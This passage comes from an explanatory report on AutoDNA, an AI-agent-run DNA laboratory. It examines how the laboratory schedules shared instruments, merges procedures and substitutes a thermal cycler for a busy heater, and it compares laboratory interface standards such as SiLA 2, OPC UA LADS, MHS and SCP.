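Operating systems use the same division of labour. A programmer writes as if no other program were using the processor, and the operating system switches between programs many times a second. This division suits the code agent because it writes each program without information about what other users will request later.

Laboratory instruments are harder to share than processors. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that software cannot cleanly divide an instrument's time into slices. A processor can pause a program for a few milliseconds and resume it with nothing lost, but if a heater switched to another user's temperature after three minutes, the enzymes in the first user's tubes would keep reacting. The hardware agent therefore has to give an instrument to one job for a whole step, or to several jobs that need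 the same conditions.

It also has to prevent deadlock, in which two programs each hold something the other needs, so neither can continue. For example, one program might reserve the robotic arm and wait for a place in the heater, while another has tubes in the heater and is waiting for the arm to remove them. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress, 2026) describes how a robotic platform that makes porous crystals avoids this. Each component has a software lock that only one task can hold at a time. A task checks that its sample is ready, then locks a place in the heater, and only then locks the arm. It releases the arm after each move, so the arm can serve other samples during the reaction.

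江 reports that the 2026 version of AutoDNA tracks instrument status and allocates machines so that several tasks can run within their timing and operating constraints. Neither that report nor the preprint describes the rules for locking. Zhu and colleagues' proposed protocol includes explicit reservations, which give one agent exclusive use of an instrument and the sample in it.

### Merging similar procedures

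While the agents searched for a better way to synthesize DNA, the planner agent produced similar procedures that were all worth trying. A laboratory that ran them separately would repeat the same additions, incubations and washes for each. According to Yang and colleagues, most laboratories do this, even when the overlap is obvious to the people running the experiments.

AutoDNA's hardware agent combined the procedures into one program. The code agent had left the tube positions unspecified, so the hardware agent could put the reactions in a single row. A multi-channel pipette, which has several tips side by side, then filled the whole row in one motion. The hardware agent merged the later steps, such as washing, in the same way. The total time fell from 1,434.7 minutes to 398.7 minutes, a 3.60-fold speedup.

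The preprint's text mentions two procedures, but its drawing shows four programs being merged, and four fits the times better. The procedures took 1,434.7 minutes one after the other and 399 minutes when merged. If there were only two, the longer one would take at least 717 minutes, so merging alone could not reduce the total to 399. Four equal programs would take about 359 minutes each, only about 40 minutes less than the merged run.

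A simple model shows how the gain depends on the number of programs. Suppose *n* equal programs can share a fraction *s* of their running time, and the machines have to do the rest separately for each. Merging then speeds up the work by a factor of

$$\frac{n}{s + n(1-s)}.$$

For four programs and a factor of 3.60, *s* is about 0.96. Such a high value is plausible because DNA synthesis involves a lot of waiting, which takes no longer for four tubes than for one. With the same *s*, merging two programs would give a factor of about 1.9, and merging eight would give more than 6. So the factor of 3.60 depends heavily on how many similar procedures the agents happened to produce.

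The arrangement of the tubes also affects the gain. Wu, Wang and Coley (2025), in *Optimization of Robotic Liquid Handling as a Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem*, studied pipettes with eight individually controlled tips. All eight can enter one column of a 96-well plate at once, but only three fit into a column of a 12-well plate. The order of transfers matters too, because the pipette loses time whenever consecutive transfers use wells its tips cannot reach together.

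Researchers treated the pipette as a delivery van that can make eight deliveries per trip, and used standard route-planning software to find a fast order for the transfers. On randomly generated tasks, this cut pipetting time by up to 37% compared with a simple sorting rule. For a real materials experiment, three minutes of computing on a laptop saved 61 minutes of pipetting. AutoDNA's hardware agent could pass its transfer list to similar software, since finding a good order does not require a language model.

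Merging has limits because tubes in the same heating block have to share its temperature, and the arm has to remove a tube early if its procedure has a shorter incubation. A merged batch also gives the planner agent all its results at once. If the procedures ran in sequence, a poor first result might lead the agent to change or skip the second. McDannald and colleagues describe this as an open problem: larger batches produce data faster, but the later experiments in a batch may be less informative because the agent chose them without the earlier results.

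Reports on the 2026 paper give a different figure. EconoTimes reports a 3.2-fold speedup for concurrent protocols, and 网易科技 similarly says that the time fell to about a third. Neither gives the times in minutes or the number of protocols, or says whether the protocols came from one user. The figure may therefore come from a different experiment, and it is not evidence that AutoDNA became slower after the preprint.

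### Three users and one heater

In the preprint's other scenario, three users submitted requests at the same time, one for poly(A) tailing (which adds a run of identical bases to the end of a strand), one for sequencing library preparation, and one for a nucleic acid test. The code agent's program for the library preparation used the heater for a constant-temperature step, but the tailing experiment was already using it.

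The preprint's drawing shows the agents resolving the conflict during the run:

1. The program fails to move the tubes to the heater, and the hardware agent pauses it.
2. The hardware agent asks the code agent for a version that uses a different instrument.
3. The code agent uses the atomic services to identify the thermal cycler as a suitable replacement, and rewrites the step.
4. The hardware agent adds instructions for adjusting the tubes and resumes the program.

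The busy times in this table are the preprint's utilization rates multiplied by its total times.

| 2025 preprint | Sequential baseline | AutoDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 472.7 minutes | 303.9 minutes |
| Heater utilization | 55.0% | 79.0% |
| Heater busy time | 260 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Thermal cycler utilization | 47.6% | 80.6% |
| Thermal cycler busy time | 225 minutes | 245 minutes |

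AutoDNA saved 168.8 minutes, making it 1.56 times as fast as the baseline. Elsewhere in the preprint, Wu and colleagues write that AutoDNA triples throughput when several users share it, but their only multi-user experiment does not support this. The only gain above threefold comes from merging one user's procedures.

Based on the busy times, about 20 minutes of work moved from the heater to the thermal cycler. Utilization rose because the two machines together did the same 485 minutes of work in less time overall.

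Moving a 20-minute step to another instrument can save much more than 20 minutes. If the library preparation had to wait two hours for the heater, every later step in that experiment would start two hours late. But the saving could also come from running the experiments side by side, which does not require substitution. The published figures do not separate the two effects.

Without the substitution, the heater would have had 260 minutes of work and the thermal cycler 225. Working in parallel with no other delays, they could have finished in 260 minutes, well under AutoDNA's 303.9. A real schedule would take longer, because each experiment's steps have to happen in order and the arm and pipettes are sometimes busy. Still, a good scheduler might have matched AutoDNA's time without moving any of the heater's work to the thermal cycler.

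### When one instrument can replace another

Two instruments are functionally equivalent in a step if both can do what the step requires, so they may be equivalent in one step and not in another. For example, a thermal cycler can often replace a heater in a step that holds a single temperature, but a heater can rarely do the repeated heating and cooling needed to copy DNA.

Commercial heaters and thermal cyclers are not fully interchangeable. The makers of AutoDNA's heater and thermal cycler are not public, so the specifications here come from Opentrons. Opentrons' *Thermocycler* describes a block that ranges from 4 to 99 °C, with a heated lid that helps prevent evaporation. The machine takes only 96-well plates with 0.2-millilitre wells and volumes of 10 to 100 microlitres, according to the data sheet *Thermocycler GEN2* (2023). The plain heating and cooling block described in Opentrons'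 *Temperature Module* also holds 1.5- and 2-millilitre tubes.

| What the step requires | Plain heater | Thermal cycler |
|---|---|---|
| 50 µL in a small-well plate at 37 °C for 20 minutes | Suitable | Suitable |
| The same reaction in a 1.5 mL tube | Suitable | The tube does not fit |
| 500 µL at 37 °C | Suitable | The volume is too large |
| 30 rapid cycles between 95 and 60 °C | Usually too slow | Suitable |
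| Shaking during incubation | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| A small volume at 65 °C for several hours | Liquid may evaporate | Suitable with the heated lid |

Speed matters most for rapid cycling. At its fastest, the Opentrons machine heats by 4.25 °C per second and cools by 2 °C per second, so changing between 95 and 60 °C and back takes

$$\frac{35}{2} + \frac{35}{4.25} \approx 26 \text{ seconds}.$$

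Over thirty cycles, the temperature changes take about 13 minutes. A heater that changed by 0.1 °C per second in both directions would need almost six hours for them, even though it can reach both temperatures. An agent that compared only the temperature ranges would wrongly judge the two machines equivalent.

Some mismatches can be repaired, such as by pipetting the liquid into another tube when the first does not fit. The adjustment that AutoDNA's hardware agent inserted may have been such a transfer or may only have changed the tubes' positions.

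### What the agent needs to know

To judge a substitution, the code agent needs a description of each machine that states its temperature range, its heating and cooling rates, the labware and volumes it accepts, and whether it can shake or has a heated lid. The description should also state when the timer starts. Yang and colleagues cite an incubator whose manual recommends waiting at least two hours after the display reaches the set temperature. A 24-hour incubation could therefore be timed from when the software sends the command or from when the temperature is stable, hours later.

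The agent needs equally precise information about the step, and the heater program it is replacing does not contain all of it. A program that contains only "37 °C for 20 minutes" doesn't show whether the sample must be shaken or protected from evaporation, because a plain heater has no setting for either. The agent has to get the missing information from the written procedure or from its knowledge of the chemistry.

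The new machine may also require values that the old program never contained. The thermal cycler described in *Temperature Control Modes* normally uses the sample's volume to calculate the sample's temperature, since liquid warms more slowly than the metal block around it. If the volume is set to zero, the calculated temperature is the same as the block's. Opentrons' software uses 25 microlitres if no volume is given. For a 50-microlitre reaction, this could start the timer a few seconds early. The error is trivial in a 20-minute incubation but could matter in a ten-second step repeated 30 times.

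A description should also distinguish preferences from physical limits. skills.cat's *opentrons thermocycler*, a set of instructions for AI agents on a third-party website, advises against using the thermal cycler for shaking, for temperatures outside its range or for simple temperature control. The machine cannot shake or reach temperatures outside its range, but it can hold one temperature. Advising against that last use is sensible when a cheaper heater is available, but an agent that treated the advice as a strict rule would have rejected the substitution AutoDNA made.

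Even two suitable machines may give slightly different results, for example if one runs half a degree warmer than its display shows. This would rarely spoil a single incubation, but it could mislead a user who compared samples across the two machines. Wu and colleagues report times and utilization for the three-user scenario, but not the quality of the DNA library. They therefore show that the substitution was possible and saved time, but not that the thermal cycler worked as well as the heater.

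### How strong a comparison this is

Both of the preprint's speed-ups are relative to jobs that run largely one after another. This baseline is realistic for many laboratories because most automation systems, according to Yang and colleagues, use fixed schedules or serve jobs in order of arrival. But it is easy to beat. McDannald and colleagues call sequential execution naive and note that even the simple schedulers used for computer processors would improve on it.

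Their own scheduler uses conventional software. It treats planning the laboratory's work as a job-shop problem, in which each job needs several machines in a certain order. A program called a constraint solver searches for the plan that takes the least total time while obeying fixed rules. For example, a centrifuge holds six samples and cannot accept another while spinning, and a reaction must start within four minutes of adding the ingredients. The solver planned 16 syntheses in about 28 seconds. When an AI agent requested eight more partway through, the solver revised the plan in 1.4 seconds.

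This scheduler can also choose between interchangeable machines, such as by assigning a drying step to any free reactor. *AlabOS* (2024), the software for the A-Lab materials laboratory, similarly lets a task request a type of furnace instead of a particular one. AutoDNA's code agent went further by finding a replacement of a different type and rewriting the program for it. A person could give a conventional scheduler the same option by listing the thermal cycler as an alternative for certain heating steps. The language model is most useful for substitutions that nobody thought to list, but these also most need checking.

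A fairer test would run the same requests with a conventional scheduler and no substitutions, with the same scheduler and a list of substitutions written by a person, and with AutoDNA's agents. It would also need many more combinations of requests than the preprint's two scenarios, including some in which the obvious replacement is wrong. For example, if the heater were busy and the waiting sample needed shaking, a good agent would wait for the heater instead of using the thermal cycler.

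Total time is also an incomplete measure when the jobs belong to different people, because a schedule can finish all three requests sooner and still delay the most important one. A farmer waiting for a swine fever result would probably want the nucleic acid test to go first, even if the library preparation then finished an hour later. Wu and colleagues do not report how long each user waited, or whether users can mark a request as urgent. McDannald and colleagues' scheduler treats every job as equally valuable.

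## One laboratory's interface and a standard for all laboratories

AutoDNA's atomic services are standardized within one laboratory, so that its software calls every machine in the same way. A standard for all laboratories would need agreement between instrument makers and laboratories, so that a newly bought instrument works with software its owner already has. Neither the 2025 preprint nor the reports of the 2026 paper mention an agreement with a maker, a device standard, or a second laboratory that uses the services.

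AutoDNA's interface works with the instruments in one laboratory because that laboratory made an adapter for each of them. Other laboratories would have to make their own adapters. With a standard for all laboratories, instrument makers would follow one specification, as makers of computers and mice do with USB.

### Zou's argument for an industry standard

In his commentary on the 2026 paper, as 网易科技 summarizes it, James Zou argues that the second kind of standard is necessary:

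1. Instruments from different makers may have different programming interfaces.
2. An automated procedure is therefore hard to move from one laboratory to another.
3. So unless there is an industry-standard interface between AI agents and instruments, each autonomous laboratory could end up as a custom engineering project.

Anthropic describes a microscopy setup at the Janelia research campus in Virginia that needed programs from seven vendors with no shared interface, and equipment at Carnegie Mellon University that ran on three computers with incompatible interfaces.

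A procedure is easier to move between laboratories in ordinary language than as code. AutoDNA's planner agent writes steps such as "mix, incubate, measure fluorescence", which another laboratory could use as they stand. The Python program generated from those steps would run there only if that laboratory had services with the same names, arguments and meanings. A laboratory with its own code agent could generate a new program from the written procedure, which makes Zou's second step less certain than it would have been a few years ago. But the two laboratories would then be running different programs. If AutoDNA's program closed the tubes before incubation and the other did not, their results could differ, and the cause would not appear in either laboratory's written procedure.

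Jiang, Lou and colleagues (2025) share the complaint in Zou's conclusion, writing in *SCP* that most agent-run science systems are bespoke and tied to a single laboratory or platform. They were introducing their own protocol, so they had a reason to stress the problem. Another laboratory that calls itself AI-native uses a different design. In *An AI-Native Biofoundry for Autonomous Enzyme Engineering*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe connecting their agents to equipment through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an approach they call "brand-agnostic". In three rounds, their laboratory found variants of a DNA-copying enzyme with a sequencing error rate 37% lower than a commercial reference. This result is good evidence that the laboratory works, but not that its control software would work with other brands of equipment.

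### Whether agents that read manuals still need a standard

Milad Abolhasani, the chemical engineer who praised AutoDNA for its automation and easy integration of varied equipment, co-wrote a 2023 review of self-driving laboratories with Eugenia Kumacheva. Wu and colleagues cite that review. According to VnExpress, Abolhasani also told reporters that the future of science will involve many automated laboratories.

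His praise is consistent with Zou's point, because a laboratory can add equipment easily and still be unable to share its programs. But it suggests a possible reply to Zou. If an agent can turn any manual into working services with little effort, each laboratory can build its own interface without waiting for makers to agree on one. This would also help with old instruments, which laboratories often keep for a decade or more and makers have little reason to update.

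The reply is strongest for instruments that have a documented programming interface. Even there, every laboratory has to check its own agent's work. Suppose an agent describes 98% of instruments correctly and its errors are independent. A laboratory with 25 instruments would have a

$$1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 0.40$$

chance of at least one faulty description, and other laboratories might have different faults. If they all used the maker's description, they would share any fault in it, but the first laboratory to find the fault could have it corrected for everyone.

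Manual-reading agents could also make a standard easier to adopt. In *Assessment and pilot lab automation solution for pRED Building 12*, a master's thesis at the drug company Roche, Berger used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to convert a laboratory balance's commands into the format of SiLA 2, an existing standard. The results were promising, but the method still needed human oversight and better documentation. Current models should need less help than that 2024 model, though no model can recover a command that the maker never documented. An agent that can write a description of an instrument for one laboratory can probably also write it in a shared format that other laboratories can use.

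### SiLA 2: a common way to call an instrument

The Standardization in Lab Automation (SiLA) consortium released its first standards in 2009 and later replaced them with SiLA 2. SiLA's *Standards to Power the Lab* describes version 1.1 of SiLA 2, in which an instrument can open the connection to its controlling software. This helps when a laboratory's network blocks connections from outside.

Under SiLA 2, each instrument acts as a server and its control software acts as a client. The server offers features, each covering one aspect of the instrument's behaviour. A feature contains commands, which the client can call with parameters, and properties, which it can read or subscribe to. A thermal cycler might have a temperature feature with a command to set the target and a property for the current temperature. The client can automatically find servers on the network and retrieve a list of their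 features and commands, so nobody has to look them up in a manual.

The equipment maker CETONI explains in *SiLA 2 Add-on* that a structured text file, in XML format, describes the features. *SiLA 2 going fancy with features* (2020) shows that each definition has an identifier for programs, and a display name and description for people. The example describes a storage feature as "Feature allowing to interact with automated storage remote controls". A language model would not learn from that sentence which plates fit or what must happen before a plate can move. Makers could use the same field for fuller descriptions, similar to those in AutoDNA's services.

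SiLA 2 also limits the range of error categories, because client software usually has only a few ways to respond to an error. It treats transport equipment like any other instrument. In the consortium's example, the laboratory's management software commands a plate handler to load a plate reader, waits for a success message, starts the reading, and has the handler return the plates to storage.

UniteLabs, which sells SiLA 2 connectors, tells customers that once they know how to work with one, they know how to work with all of them. The connectors do share a structure, but their functions can differ because the consortium keeps the core specification stable and allows vendor-specific extensions in the features. One maker's thermal cycler could offer "set temperature" while another's offers only "run method", and a program written for the first would fail on the second. To make the program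 portable, both makers would have to implement the same feature as well as the core specification.

Berger's pilot at Roche used SiLA 2 to connect a balance, a pH meter and a robotic arm for preparing buffer solutions. Berger wrote the servers, ran them on both Windows and Linux, and tried the balance server with two more balance models. He could integrate all the planned devices, although older ones were difficult. SLAS, a professional society for laboratory automation, lists open-source SiLA 2 code in four languages and extensions for robotics and labware. Its user ratings for the standard are 4 for adoption and 3 for vendor support, presumably out of 5.

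### OPC UA LADS: a common account of an instrument's condition

The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) builds on OPC UA, an open communication standard for industrial automation. The OPC Foundation developed LADS with two German industry associations, Spectaris and VDMA. The first release, *OPC 30500-1* (2023), came out on 30 November 2023. Version 1.0.1 replaced it on 18 January 2024. According to the OPC Foundation's *Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard* (2023), the new version added a page about the standard's owners and made no technical changes.

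The OPC Foundation's *General information on LADS and OPC UA* explains that LADS represents each device in two ways. A hardware view covers the physical machine, including its serial information, calibration and parts such as a lid or motor. A functional view covers what the machine can do, the programs it can run and the results it produces. For a thermal cycler, a client could read the last calibration date in the hardware view and start a heating program in the functional view.

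LADS describes an instrument's state in particular detail. It defines state machines for the whole device and for its functional units. Each state machine is a fixed set of conditions with rules for moving between them. During a program, the client can read the current step and estimates of the total running time. It can also read a temperature and its set point separately, so it does not have to infer from a "ready" status whether a thermal cycler's block is hot. AutoDNA's hardware agent could use this information to estimate when the cycler will be free for another user.

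The standard covers samples less fully. The OPC Foundation's *Use cases* includes a device's location, partly to help mobile robots navigate, but lists sample tracking as future work. In *Scope*, the foundation writes that a later part of the standard may cover samples and consumables. Laboratory software would still need to keep its own record of which rack the arm had put a tube in and how many pipette tips remained.

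LADS uses the same general building blocks for every kind of device, so makers can still choose different names for similar functions. Linking those names to a shared vocabulary is one remedy. The OPC Foundation's *Breakthrough in smarter labs* reports that this was demonstrated at a hackathon in April 2025, using terms from the Allotrope Foundation, which develops common vocabularies for laboratory data. If one maker called a setting "target" and another called it "block temperature", both could link their names to the same definition, and software could use that definition to match them.

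Products have been slower to arrive. The equipment maker 2mag advertises the interface in *LADS*, but Berger found a lack of commercial products, and reference software only in C++ and C#. Berger's survey at a 2024 trade fair also found LADS less established among makers than SiLA 2. The thesis recommends that Roche ask for SiLA 2 when buying new equipment and keep watching LADS. Such purchasing rules could matter more than further technical work, since Berger's interviews suggested that customer demand strongly influences what makers adopt.

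Neither standard was designed mainly for language models, but other software can connect language models to them. Prosys OPC's *Prosys Forge 2026.1 Released* announces a product with an MCP interface that lets AI agents access OPC UA data. The company sells it mainly for factories, and the announcement does not mention LADS.

### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic designed the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) for AI agents from the start. The company began the work with Janelia and opened a research preview on 27 August 2026. An MHS driver has simple commands to read a value, such as the current temperature, or write one, such as a new target. It also makes the device discoverable in a standard format. An agent can use the driver through MCP, typed commands or code.

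Users supply much of the description by writing tags in ordinary language or answering an agent's questions about their equipment. The driver turns the tags into a reference file. Users can include facts that a manual leaves out or that apply only to their own equipment, such as which corner of a heating block runs cold. Anthropic gives the example of a robotic arm's weight. AutoDNA's code agent works from technical documentation, so it could easily miss such details unless someone wrote them down.

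Anthropic says that connecting a laboratory's hardware typically takes weeks or months, and that its product, MHS, reduces this to hours or minutes. The announcement does not define when an integration counts as finished. An agent might get its first temperature reading within minutes, but testing every limit and error would take much longer.

The early MHS projects cover a wider range of settings than AutoDNA's single laboratory. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon ran experiments with a liquid handler, a plate reader, an arm and cameras about three times faster than before. At the University of Washington, a doctoral student had an agent watch a DNA-copying reaction and stop it at the right moment. QuEra, a quantum computing company, used MHS to develop a controller that restores a laser's required frequency without human help 99.3% of the time.

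In the four published pilots that noze's *Model Hardware Standard* examines, the agent mainly produced a fixed script that could then run without it. AutoDNA's code agent works in much the same way. A script written for one set of drivers may still need changes to work with another.

MHS works with models from any company. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (Forlini, 2026) describes MHS as the company's first foray into physical AI. For now, laboratories and companies have to apply for access to the research preview, but Anthropic plans to make the standard open source later. Several equipment makers are adding or testing support, including Tecan for one of its pipetting systems. MHS does not yet work with devices that have no programming interface.

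The limits in an MHS reference file could also matter legally in Europe. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* points out that the EU's Machinery Regulation covers AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027. A maker that relies on such a function may then need an outside body to assess the function, whichever interface the agent uses.

### SCP-Lab and a Shanghai instrument operating system

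The Science Context Protocol (SCP), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers whole experiments as well as individual devices. A central hub turns a request into a plan in JSON, a structured text format. Each step in the plan specifies a tool, its settings, the expected output and the earlier steps it depends on. Local servers then carry out the steps using instruments or software.

The hub records whether a task is running, paused, completed or failed. For physical steps, it checks the device's acknowledgements and sensor readings. If something goes wrong, it can pause the work, cancel later steps or reverse earlier ones where this is safe. Changes to a file are easy to reverse, and a robotic arm's movements can sometimes be reversed, but activator cannot be removed from a reaction tube once it has been added.

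Jiang, Lou and colleagues argue that MCP treats tool calls as isolated messages, so laboratories that use it may invent incompatible ways to describe an experiment. SCP addresses this with a common plan format, but a developer must still write an adapter for each instrument and name its actions. The team's platform has more than 1,600 tools, but most are databases, calculations and specialized models, so the total is a poor measure of how much laboratory hardware the platform supports.

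The Shanghai Software Center's instrument operating system, Yiyuan Zhiheng (仪元智衡), gives a better idea of the hardware work. According to 何 (2026), in *上海为国产科学仪器打造“AI大脑”*, the team began by buying a second-hand mass spectrometer and taking it apart. More than 30 people built the first version in under a year. It stores over 10,000 testing methods as plug-ins, so a user can ask to measure the catechins in a tea sample and the system will find a suitable method. A complete testing method is much larger than an atomic service. It suits routine tests, but an agent would need smaller functions to change one step of a new DNA synthesis.

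上海科技 reported on 1 December 2026 that two teams had spent two weeks connecting this operating system to SCP-Lab, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's system for running experiments through SCP. The teams first agreed on which settings the agent would send, which functions the instrument would offer, and how it would return status and data. They then ran the test for preservatives and sweeteners in a drink using a liquid chromatograph, which separates the chemicals in a liquid. Staff still did most of the sample preparation and transport. The teams also tested an infrared spectrometer. The system held back the next command if an instrument's condition was abnormal. The developers worked remotely and watched the equipment through a camera.

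Both instruments returned data, but the next instrument will still need its own adaptation. A spectrometer may finish a measurement in 10 to 20 seconds, while a chromatograph often takes more than ten minutes per sample, so the agent has to keep checking the chromatograph's status. An instrument that produces much more data may need a new way to transfer it.

The two-week figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's hours or minutes because it includes joining two large software systems for the first time, and some of that work won't have to be repeated. The time needed for the third and fourth instruments would be a better measure.

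The Shanghai Software Center is also developing a lower software layer based on OpenHarmony, the operating system on AutoDNA's control terminals. The two projects could therefore share some software, but neither 何 nor 江 reports any connection between them. Even with the same operating system, two thermal cyclers can offer different functions.

### The interfaces side by side

In this table, "unknown" means that the public accounts do not settle the point.

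| | AutoDNA | SiLA 2 | OPC UA LADS | MHS | SCP-Lab with Yiyuan Zhiheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the description | Code agent, from technical documentation | Maker or integrator | Maker or integrator | User, with an agent's help if wanted; some makers | Developer of each adapter |
| Intended reader | Language model and code | Conventional software, with text for people | Conventional software | Language model and code | Agents and conventional software |
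| State | Hardware agent tracks it; format unknown | Readable properties | Detailed common states | Readable values; common set of states unknown | Common task states; instrument details vary |
| Errors | Common format unknown | Standard categories | Alarms and health status | Fault detection in pilots; common format unknown | Checks, pauses and some reversal |
| Transport | Services for arms and pipettes | Plate handlers and robots as servers | Device location; sample tracking still to come | Arms as devices | Robots possible under SCP; people carried samples in this test |
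| Openness | Unknown | Free and open | Open standard | Limited preview; open source planned | SCP is open source; operating system unknown |
| Demonstrated | More than 20 types in one laboratory (2026 paper) | Products from several suppliers; Roche pilot | Hackathon demonstration; early products | Pilots in several laboratories and companies | One chromatograph and one spectrometer |

AutoDNA has the longest reported run in one laboratory, while SiLA 2 has stronger evidence of use across organizations. A laboratory could combine the two systems. AutoDNA's code agent could describe a SiLA 2 command in the language its planner needs, and the hardware agent could use LADS states to schedule that command. Nobody has reported trying this with AutoDNA.

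### Replacing the thermal cycler

Suppose AutoDNA's thermal cycler breaks, and the laboratory buys another maker's model. The virus test calls `set_temp(39)` and `start(5)` in each of its five rounds. The old machine accepts a temperature and a time in minutes, but the new one accepts only a complete program with times in seconds, and it also requires a lid temperature and a sample volume.

The code agent, or a person, could keep the two old services and change what happens underneath:

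```python
# Illustrative example, not AutoDNA's own code
def set_temp(self, celsius):
    self.target = celsius

def start(self, minutes):
    self.driver.run_program(
        steps=[(self.target, minutes * 60)],
        lid_celsius=105,
        volume_ul=50)
```

The virus test can now run without edits to its program, but the new code contains two values that the old calls never supplied. One of them, a volume of 50 microlitres, suits this test but would be wrong for a 20-microlitre reaction. The laboratory could make the volume an argument of `start`, but it would then have to check every program that uses it.

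The timing may also change. If the new machine spends three minutes heating its lid before every program, five rounds would add 15 minutes to a 25-minute incubation, and the reaction might continue slowly during the extra time. A weak sample could then rise above the user's threshold of 3000 when it would have stayed below it on the old machine, even though the calls were identical and every command succeeded. Keeping the lid hot between rounds might solve the problem, if the new machine allows it.

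A common standard would remove some of this work but not all of it.

| Work | Would a common standard remove it? |
|---|---|
| Connect the new machine | Mostly, if the maker supplies a compatible interface |
| Describe its functions and limits | Mostly, if the maker's description is complete |
| Change existing programs | Only if both machines offer the same functions with the same meanings |
| Update the simulation check | Partly; software could read the new limits, but not necessarily the machine's shape |
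| Set the arm's new positions | No |
| Test the temperature, timing and results | No |

With SiLA 2, the old program could work unchanged if both makers had implemented the same temperature feature. With LADS, the laboratory would probably have to prepare a new heating program but could monitor it as before. With MHS, someone would describe the new machine, and an agent could revise the script. With SCP, a developer would write a new adapter, and the experiment plan could stay the same if the adapter kept the old action's name and settings.

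Whichever interface it used, the laboratory would still have to program the arm with the new block's position and how its lid opens. It should then put a temperature probe in a tube, time a five-minute incubation, and run samples with known results, including some close to the threshold. If the old machine still worked well enough, the laboratory could split each sample between the two machines to compare them.
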